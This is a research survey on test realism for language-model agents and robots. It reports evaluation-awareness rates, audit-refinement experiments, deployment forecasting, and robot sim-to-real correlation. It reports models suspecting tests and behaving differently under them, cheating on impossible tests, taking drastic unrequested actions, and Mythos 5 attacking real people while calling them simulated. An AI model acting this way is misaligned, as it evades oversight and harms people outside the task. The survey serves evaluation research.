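Souly and colleagues distinguish task-driven suspicion, which comes from the job itself, from environment-driven suspicion, which comes from fake surroundings. To separate the two, they logged their own institute's Claude Code sessions, had a language model summarise the task in each, and ran the same tasks in a simulation, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment. Their simulator copied Claude Code's tools and message formats, which they had worked out by intercepting its traffic.

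On these ordinary tasks, the Anthropic models tested could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. The best model was right in 62% of pairs, which implies a distance of at least 0.13. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the same models still picked out the simulated sessions. Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of these scenarios when it could reason first, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

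Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself does little damage if the agent will meet the same tasks in deployment, because it will be just as suspicious there. The same argument applies to the missing backup on the file server if the agent has no memory of earlier episodes. The argument is weaker for the tasks that matter most, which developers may not yet give to any model. Once they do, the agent may see months of ordinary work around the dangerous moment, which could convince it that the situation is real.

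More recent models raise the possibility of a test far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unwanted tendencies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

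The 96% figure alone does not measure detectability, which also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in deployment. If it were also suspicious of 96% of comparable real tasks, its suspicion would not distinguish the two settings. If it were suspicious of 1% of them, the distance would be at least 0.95.

### Buying realism with computation

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how realism grows with the computing power a tester spends on each audit. In the paper's "critique refinement" method, the auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result. A second copy of the target model criticises whatever looks artificial, the auditor revises the draft, and another copy chooses the version that looks more like deployment.

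The main setting starts with four drafts, refines each one twice, and then compares the best version of each. A turn therefore takes about 31 model calls instead of one: four drafts, eight critiques, eight revisions and eleven comparisons. The table gives the results for 149 seed instructions and the minimum distance that each win rate implies.

| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Minimum distance, ordinary | Minimum distance, refined |
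|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from repeatedly refining one draft. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of refinement raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrefined drafts barely changed it. With each critique, the auditor has a specific flaw to remove, whereas a fresh draft is likely to contain the same kinds of flaws as the last. In a variant with a different selection rule, the win rate plateaued at a different value for each target, so more computation may not close the gap for the models that detect tests best.

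As the audits became more realistic, they also drifted from what they were meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how well each audit kept to its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the sixteen rounds on Sonnet 4.6, that score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The easiest way to make an audit look like ordinary work is to remove the temptation it was supposed to contain. With GPT-5.5 as target, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in the main setting because of the critiques GPT-5.5 wrote. Only about 9% of them addressed the specific goal of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and the score recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. The realism gains persisted among audits that stayed close to their instructions, so the drift does not account for them.

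A tester could instead use the computation for longer audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try other approaches, which took about as much computation as refinement. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt reached a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits. But the most alarming attempt drew out worse behaviour than refinement did. Longer audits would therefore suit a tester searching for any failure at all, though a tester who worries that the target behaves better when it suspects a test would prefer refined audits.

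A rising win rate is not always progress, because above 50% the judge picks the audit as the real session more often than it picks the real session itself. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, the variant method raised the win rate from 66% to 83%. Reversing the judge's answers would have identified the real session 66% of the time at first and 83% at the end, so the minimum distance rose from 0.18 to 0.42. Refinement had made the audits match what Haiku labels as deployment, which differs from actual deployment. A tester should aim for 50% and check with judges other than the model that edited the test.

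Ahlqvist and colleagues also improved the surroundings directly by running the target inside the program developers use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The program supplies its real system prompt, tools and reminders, while the auditor still makes up the user and the tool results. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant.

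They then repeated the test that separates the effect of the environment from that of the task. They started audits from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither refinement nor the real program alone brought the win rate to 20%. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results on ordinary tasks with earlier models. The two experiments used different simulators, but the contrast suggests that realism measured with one generation of models may not hold for the next.

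### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid inventing most of the environment by reusing one that already exists. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The conversation before that reply comes from real use, so it contains few signs of a test. Each test ends after one reply, which saves the effort of simulating what would happen next.

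These simulated deployments were compared with conventional tests, including exam questions, coding benchmarks and scenarios designed to reveal scheming or reward hacking. The simulated deployments and the conventional tests all tested GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
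| The model's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how overseers will judge it | 62–76% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In conventional alignment tests, the model's own reasoning showed awareness about 70 to 1,500 times as often as in real use. Ratios can mislead here because total variation distance depends on differences. Under the separate copy's labels, the rates in conventional tests and real use differ by a factor of only about 19, but by 94 percentage points, so the distance between the two is at least 0.94. Under the same labels, simulated deployments differ from real use by at most nine points. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it should, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from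 its own deployment, which a developer would not have before release.

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release, which few testers can do. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method after the model's release. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
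|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method predicted the direction of 12 of those changes correctly. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted seven correctly. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that is because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that the rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

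Of the nine forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would produce forbidden content, six were too low, two were too high and one was correct to one decimal place. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulated surroundings, not from a change in what users asked. The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test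 replies and the software in the product.

Outsiders can apply the method to public data, though less accurately. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent logs.

Replaying ordinary conversations is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling, but old conversations might not provoke a failure that depends on a new model's abilities.

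### Letting program code hold the state

An agent that edits files and sends requests needs an environment that responds. Williams and colleagues could not let an unreleased model act on live systems. A language model can simulate the responses instead, but it has no actual files, so it has to infer from the transcript what each command would have changed. Small inconsistencies can build up over hundreds of tool calls.

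Their solution was to give the simulating model something to consult. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, they supplied four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could receive the identical result
- a copy of the codebase as it stood at that moment, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
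- read-only access to network services.

When the agent runs a command that needs only the codebase, ordinary program code computes the result and tracks every change. The language model simulates only the rest. In the terms of the simulation lemma, the error at the steps computed by code is close to zero, so nearly all of the total error comes from the steps the model simulates.

A judge compared real and simulated endings of the same session. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, which is almost exactly chance. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains added up. The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, so a judge with a different approach might still find flaws. The comparison also covered only the last turn of each session, so it doesn't measure how far a simulation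 would drift if it ran from the start. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in the simulated environment, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real data, which is more direct evidence of fidelity than a judge's opinion.

### Whether realism changes behaviour

The library of real materials made audits much harder for the judge to detect, but Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible tests. With 50 audits in each condition, they could easily have missed a real change. If the model cheated about half the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points either way. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in realistic audits, but the uncertainty was again large.

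Ahlqvist and colleagues did find changes after refinement. A judge model rated the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as more concerning, and that of GPT-5.5 as less concerning. In ordinary audits, the auditor tended to announce the harmful purpose, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Refined audits hid the harm inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 complied more often. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had been drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. In refined audits, it could usually reach a responsible person, and it reported the problem to them instead.

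These results show that a crude test can overstate danger as well as understate it, but they do not isolate the effect of awareness, because refinement changed both the situations and their realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, an audit of Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage almost to zero.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test influences a model's decisions. According to a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's report on Mythos 5.2 describes an investigation of the model's internal activity during audits. The investigators connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the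 size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Even if awareness had no effect in the other 57% of audits, the measured rate of harm could be wrong by anything from zero to 43 percentage points.

An agent can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

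Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. The agent's reasoning mentioned a simulation in the one run that had real victims, so a tester who discarded all such runs would have missed it.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Tests of ability face a similar problem, because a benchmark is a small and convenient sample of the work an agent might do. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

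An earlier round showed the opposite pattern. In October, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), yet both averaged 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks, so one task could move an average by up to nine points, but a 17-point gap would take more than one task.

Hong and colleagues explain why benchmarks diverge from real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Real tasks also require the model to gather context and use tools. An index built from benchmarks omits much of this, and averaging over more benchmarks of the same kind will not add what is missing.

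### Which losses the studies measured

Each of these studies compared a simplified environment with something closer to deployment, though none was designed to measure distortion in the sense of rate-distortion theory.

| Comparison | Study | Loss it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and real sessions, on different tasks | Kissane and colleagues; Ahlqvist and colleagues | Detectability from task and environment together |
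| Simulated and real sessions on the same task | Souly and colleagues; Ahlqvist and colleagues | Detectability from the environment alone |
| Simulated and real endings of the same session | Williams and colleagues | Detectability after an identical history |
| Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour | Williams and colleagues | Gap in the probability of harm |
| Benchmark index and graded work | Hong | Difference in measured ability |

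Only the forecasts come close to the quantity a safety tester wants, and they cover common, mostly mild misbehaviour. Nobody has a deployment rate for severe harms to compare with the test rate. The forecasts also describe particular models, so they do not put a bound on the gap between test and deployment for an agent that behaves differently.

None of these studies measured, in bits, how much information the environment keeps about deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues plotted realism against the cost of running the auditor, which is useful for planning (a later section covers how to choose a point on such a curve) but doesn't measure information. An auditor can use 31 calls to polish a message without adding any facts about a real workplace. Copying in a folder of genuine code adds a great deal of information and may cost almost nothing. The studies therefore cannot show how close any of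 these environments comes to the theoretical minimum.

None of these studies kept a dangerous situation fixed, varied only the signs of a test, and measured the change in harm with enough runs to detect a small effect. Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 2% when it does not. A tester would need about 2,300 independent runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while Kissane and colleagues had 50.

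## Evidence from driving and robot simulators

Researchers can run the same robot or driving network in simulation and in reality, and check which kinds of fidelity make the simulated results match the real ones. Real trials are slow, and *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of one robot model. But a robot that drops a spoon does little damage, so testers can measure its real failure rate, which they can't do for severe harms by language-model agents.

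### The same output for different reasons

Developers of driving systems often judge synthetic images by how closely they resemble real ones. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the visual evidence behind a network's decisions in real and synthetic scenes. A network might steer left because of a pedestrian in the real scene, but because of a road sign in the synthetic copy. The outputs match, but the synthetic scene does not test whether the network notices pedestrians.

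A program searches for the smallest part of an image that it must replace to change the network's output. It repeats the search with different random seeds and averages the results into a 16-by-16 map of the regions that matter to the output. The "decisive-feature distance" is the average squared difference between the maps for a real image and its synthetic copy.

Safaei and colleagues tested three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, on 2,126 pairs of images. Each pair had a frame from a recorded drive and a computer-generated version of it. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Between visual similarity and agreement of outputs, the correlation was −0.02, 0.21 and −0.10 for the three networks. Between agreement of outputs and decisive-feature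 distance, which measures how much the evidence the network relied on differs between the two images, it was −0.21, −0.09 and 0.13. A tester who knew only how similar two images looked, or how well the outputs matched, could therefore tell little about whether the network had relied on the same evidence in both.

They also trained a program to adjust an image generator so that its images matched the real ones in appearance, output and evidence. On images held back from training, the decisive-feature distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. The last two improvements are small, since a tenth of the training pairs had distances above about 0.57. In one scene, matching without the evidence term cut the output error for drivable area by 74% but raised the distance by 16%. With the evidence term, the distance still rose by 7%.

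These results are good evidence that realistic images are not enough. They do not show that a smaller decisive-feature distance makes a simulator better at predicting real driving, because the experiments used still images and did not test driving. The measure also requires a real image for comparison, and a tester who adds a new hazard to a scene does not have one.

### Scoring a simulator by its rankings

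Robotics researchers usually compare results instead of evidence. Much of this work starts from SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that Li, Hsu and colleagues built for two common robots (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They wanted better policies to score higher in the simulator, so that developers could use it to choose between policies. They did not try to reproduce real success rates exactly.

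They scored it in two ways. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) are to a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²).

The first score is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line. The second score, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), uses only pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. The violation for such a pair is the difference between the two policies' real success rates. MMRV takes the largest violation involving each policy and averages these over all policies, so 0 is best.

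In the first version of the task in the table, the robot picks up an empty drink can. The policies include the RT-1 model at three stages of training.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

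The correlation is 0.976 and the MMRV is 0.031, both excellent scores, but the simulator ranks the three best policies in reverse order. The correlation is high mainly because the simulator separates good policies from very bad ones. The correlation falls to 0.62 among the four policies that succeed at least 75% of the time, and to −0.93 among the best three. With 75 real trials per policy, the real order of the top three could be due to chance, but the simulator would not help a developer choose between them.

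Making only part of a simulated scene realistic could make its results less like real ones. In tests with a cabinet, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points when Li and colleagues left the graphics alone. The difference fell to 14 points when they matched the background, cabinet and robot to photographs, but rose to 33 points when they matched only the cabinet and robot. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image confuse the policies.

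The simulator also predicted a new weakness. Octo-Base never succeeded in simulation when the robot arm had the wrong colours, so the team tested this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's real-world success rate fell from 29% to zero.

### Why correlation can hide bias

The best policy in the table fails in 8% of real trials and 29% of simulated ones. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If a simulator halved every failure rate, policies that succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of real trials would score 95%, 90% and 80% in simulation. The correlation would be 1 and the MMRV 0, but a tester who relied on the scores would expect only half the failures that would occur.

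Li and colleagues varied the can's mass and the gripper's friction, which changed success rates by up to 15%. The correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, and the MMRV did not change. Accurate friction is therefore unnecessary for ranking policies but necessary for estimating a failure rate.

### Newer policies

A simulator's score also depends on which policies the researchers test. According to *AutoEval* (2025), the policy Open-π0 performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five newer policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

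| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

The scores are averages over different kinds of change to the scene, such as new lighting or a new layout. In 2024, SIMPLER's average correlation on the first robot's tasks was 0.924. Both the tasks and the policies differ, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. With only five policies, a simulator that ordered them at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

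REALM was also the only one of the three in which the changes that hurt policies most were the same as in reality. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. Layout had a larger effect in VLA-Arena than in reality, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. This comparison is a stricter test of a simulator than comparing policy rankings, because policies have to fail in the simulator for reasons similar to those in reality.

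Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised its average correlation to 0.878. Such training is a drawback in a safety test, because the simulated score then comes from a slightly different policy than the one that will be deployed.

### Testing inside a learned video model

Someone has to build every object in a physics simulator, whereas a video model can learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. An early test, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies but had difficulty with contact between the robot and objects.

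Ma and colleagues compared seven video models using 324,000 short simulated segments joined into full episodes. People graded whether each episode ended as the real one had and whether it looked right. The best evaluators were the models that stayed faithful to the robot's actions over a long episode, and these did not always produce the most realistic frames. Safaei and colleagues also found that appearance is a poor guide.

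Some reported correlations are very high. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002, for six policies on 90 matched sessions each. In the second study, the model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to a generated image. Such a test can miss errors that arise only when a policy responds to what it sees, as with the robot that reads a lock's code.

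Video models can be biased in either direction. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ranked eight policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low. The two models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, although that comparison used only five real trials per policy and task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models invented successes after failed grasps. Their results fit the line

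predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087,

so a policy that always failed would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The "actual" rates came from a physics simulator, which may have errors of its own.

### Correcting the bias with real trials

A tester can estimate the bias by running some scenes both in simulation and on the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two as follows:

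estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes.

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is biased, provided the scenes are random samples from the deployment distribution. Its precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from scene to scene. If both scores have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores. The correction therefore improves precision only if ρ is above 0.5, even with unlimited simulation.

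The correlation between simulated and real results across scenes for one policy can be far lower than the correlation across policies. In tests with 60 paired trials, the correlation across scenes was 0.72 for one policy, and using simulation saved over 25% of the real trials needed for the same precision. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the same policy faced only the easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

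The method is less useful for rare harms. If a robot injures someone in 1% of episodes, there is a 55% chance that 60 real trials will include no injuries. The tester would then have almost no information about how badly the simulator misjudges injuries.

### Unsafe behaviour

A success rate can leave out harm. If a robot picks up the can but knocks over a glass, the trial still counts as a success. MMRV weights each ranking error by the difference in real success rates, so it gives no weight to errors between two policies that succeed equally often, even if one injures people more often. Even if every injury counted as a failure, rare injuries would barely change the success rate.

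According to a footnote to the SIMPLER results, operators stopped real trials of the least trained RT-1 policy on the cabinet tasks after two attempts because they judged that it might damage the robot. The study recorded a real success rate of zero. In the simulator, the policy had a success rate of 13.9%, which did not reflect the risk to the robot.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. Dangerous policies may well visit new states and exploit such errors.

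The Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behaviour directly. They edited hazards into images of a tabletop and ran a policy inside the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a video model can reveal real hazards. But the team gives no rates, so we don't know how many hazards the model misses or how many it falsely shows. Each episode also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

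Feng and colleagues' accelerated driving tests measured crashes directly but took normal traffic from a simulation. The self-driving company Waabi compares its simulator with real drives, and *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reports a realism score of 99.7%. According to the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*, the score measures how closely the vehicle's simulated reactions match its real ones. Waabi developed the metric and reported the score itself. If the score is an average over ordinary driving, it could be that high even if the simulator were wrong about every near-collision.

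### What carries over to language-model agents

The problem with correlations also applies to tests of AI agents. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the actual rates, but the least accurate forecast was far too low. Paired trials can also be used with AI agents. Yang proposes that agents, including those that use computers, do most of their training and testing in a learned world model, with occasional real trials to correct both the model and the agent.

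Testers could also adapt the comparison of evidence by removing one detail at a time from a test transcript and a matching real session to see which removals change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent refuses to delete files in the test because it noticed a made-up web address, but refuses in deployment because there is no backup. The refusals would match only by coincidence, and fixing the address could change the test result.

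The robot studies are a poorer guide to how the bias behaves. Most of these policies have no evident reason to act differently if they recognise a simulator. When Octo-Base fails with the wrong arm colours, it is probably because the images differ from those in its training data. A tester can measure that kind of error on harmless tasks and expect similar errors on other tasks that use the same images and movements.

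A language-model agent might behave the same way in tests and deployment on harmless tasks, and change its behavior only when it sees an opportunity to do harm and suspects a test. Paired trials on harmless tasks would then reveal no bias to correct. The tester would need real trials of the dangerous situation, the trials the test environment was meant to replace.

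## Choosing an environment from a Pareto frontier

A tester who could measure every kind of loss would still have to decide which environment to build. The cheapest design is rarely the most accurate, and the most accurate may be hard to interpret or dangerous to run. A Pareto frontier is the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The table shows four imaginary designs for a simulated office. The last column gives the largest gap in the probability of harm, in percentage points.

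| Design | Weeks to build | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | 10 |
| Text and a scripted database | 6 | 6 |
| Text and hand-written server logs | 7 | 8 |
| Copy of the real systems | 10 | 1 |

The design with server logs is not on the frontier, because the one with a scripted database takes less time and has a smaller gap. The other three designs are on it, and the choice between them depends on how much the tester values a week of work.

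A rate-distortion function is also a Pareto frontier, with bits on one axis and average distortion on the other. A tester who had this curve for a real environment could see how much fidelity each extra bit adds and stop adding bits when the gains become small. Rosas's June 2026 work on adaptive abstractions comes closest to this, but it covers only small problems and has a different purpose.

### Frontiers for small, known problems

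Rosas asked when an agent learning a simplified version of a problem should switch to a more detailed one. In the simplified version, an encoder replaces each state and action with an abstract one, and a decoder turns each abstract pair back into a real pair. Merging actions helps when different actions play the same role in different states. For a walking robot, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and vice versa.

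Rosas proved that

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The value error is the largest difference, over all states, between the agent's estimate of a state's value and the best achievable value. The learning error is the largest change that one more round of planning would make to any abstract estimate. The abstraction error is based on a bisimulation metric. Each state has an average distance to the states that may replace it after encoding and decoding, and the abstraction error is the largest of these averages.

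The proof starts from the standard fact that if one round of planning in the original problem changes an estimate by at most e, the estimate is within e/(1 − γ) of the optimum. Part of that change comes from unfinished planning in the simplified problem and the rest from the simplification, so e is at most the sum of the two errors.

The rule for refining follows from this sum. An agent begins with a coarse version and moves to a finer one when its learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. If the abstraction error is 0.1 and the learning error is 1, more planning could reduce the sum from 1.1 to nearly 0.1. Once the learning error is also 0.1, even unlimited planning could only halve the sum.

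To get a range of versions, Rosas minimises

(bits about states) + λ · (bits about actions) + β · (average distortion)

with a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and raises β to get more detail. The experiments set λ to 1 and traced frontiers for three standard problems. In Four Rooms, an agent walks through a grid to a changing goal. In Taxi, it collects and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door on the way to its goal.

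The table gives the size of each simplified problem as a fraction of the original number of state-action pairs. For the adaptive method, this is an effective size, where an abstraction that keeps I bits about the state-action pair counts as 2^I pairs. The last three columns describe the first version from which the adaptive method got an optimal policy.

| Problem | Original pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact merging of states and actions | Adaptive method | Its states | Its actions |
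|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.000 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Merging only identical states saved nothing in any of the three, which fits the earlier point that exact equality is rare. The adaptive method kept between 13% and 32% of the effective pairs and still found an optimal policy. It also showed that Four Rooms had more detail about states than the agent needed, while Taxi had more detail about actions, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places.

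Rosas used a fourth problem to test whether the savings grow with the problem's size. An agent looks after a ring of two to seven machines and can reboot one at a time. A machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. As Rosas added machines, the agent needed a smaller fraction of the information to come within 1% of the best return. The compressed states mostly recorded local patterns of failure and the number of machines that were down, which suggests that the method had found the problem's structure.

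These results are encouraging for planning but are weak evidence about testing. The largest planning problem has 3,006 state-action pairs, and Rosas knew every transition probability and reward exactly. Success meant finding an optimal policy, but an environment can lead to the best policy and still misrepresent how often a worse one does harm. The method also measured distortion by reward, so it could discard any harm that doesn't affect the reward.

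The experiments also avoided the problem of rare hazards by giving every state-action pair equal weight. A tester can do this only with a complete list of the pairs. Even then, an average error of 0.01 over the 416 states of Four Rooms could come from an error of 4.16 in one state and none in the rest. The rule for refining used this kind of average in the experiments, but the theorem requires the error in the worst state.

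### From planning problems to safety tests

No published study appears to have drawn a rate-distortion curve for a safety test. A related paper on agents' memory, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), measures distortion by how much compression harms decisions. In a synthetic environment, its method had the lowest distortion for a given memory budget, and the agents' losses mostly rose with distortion. This result supports choosing a distortion measure that reflects the quantity of interest. But the researchers could calculate the distortion exactly only because they knew the true rewards.

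To compress Taxi, Rosas needed the distance between every two state-action pairs, about nine million entries. A tester doesn't know the real environment in that much detail. A tester who did would already have a perfect test environment, and would compress it only to run it with less compute. The tester could instead start from the most detailed simulation available and measure what each simplification loses relative to it. The resulting frontier would help compare simplifications, but it would not show the gap between that simulation and deployment.

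Bits are also a poor measure of cost for the horizontal axis. Rosas's effective sizes discount labels that the encoder rarely uses, but a program still has to store those labels. Testers pay for model calls, engineers' time and real trials, so those are more useful to plot.

Changing the axis to money or time can change the shape of the frontier. Many methods, including Blahut-Arimoto, trace a frontier by combining the objectives into a weighted sum and varying the weight. This works for a rate-distortion function because the function is convex, as *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. It is convex because a tester can use one code for some episodes and another for the rest, which gives any weighted average of their rates and distortions.

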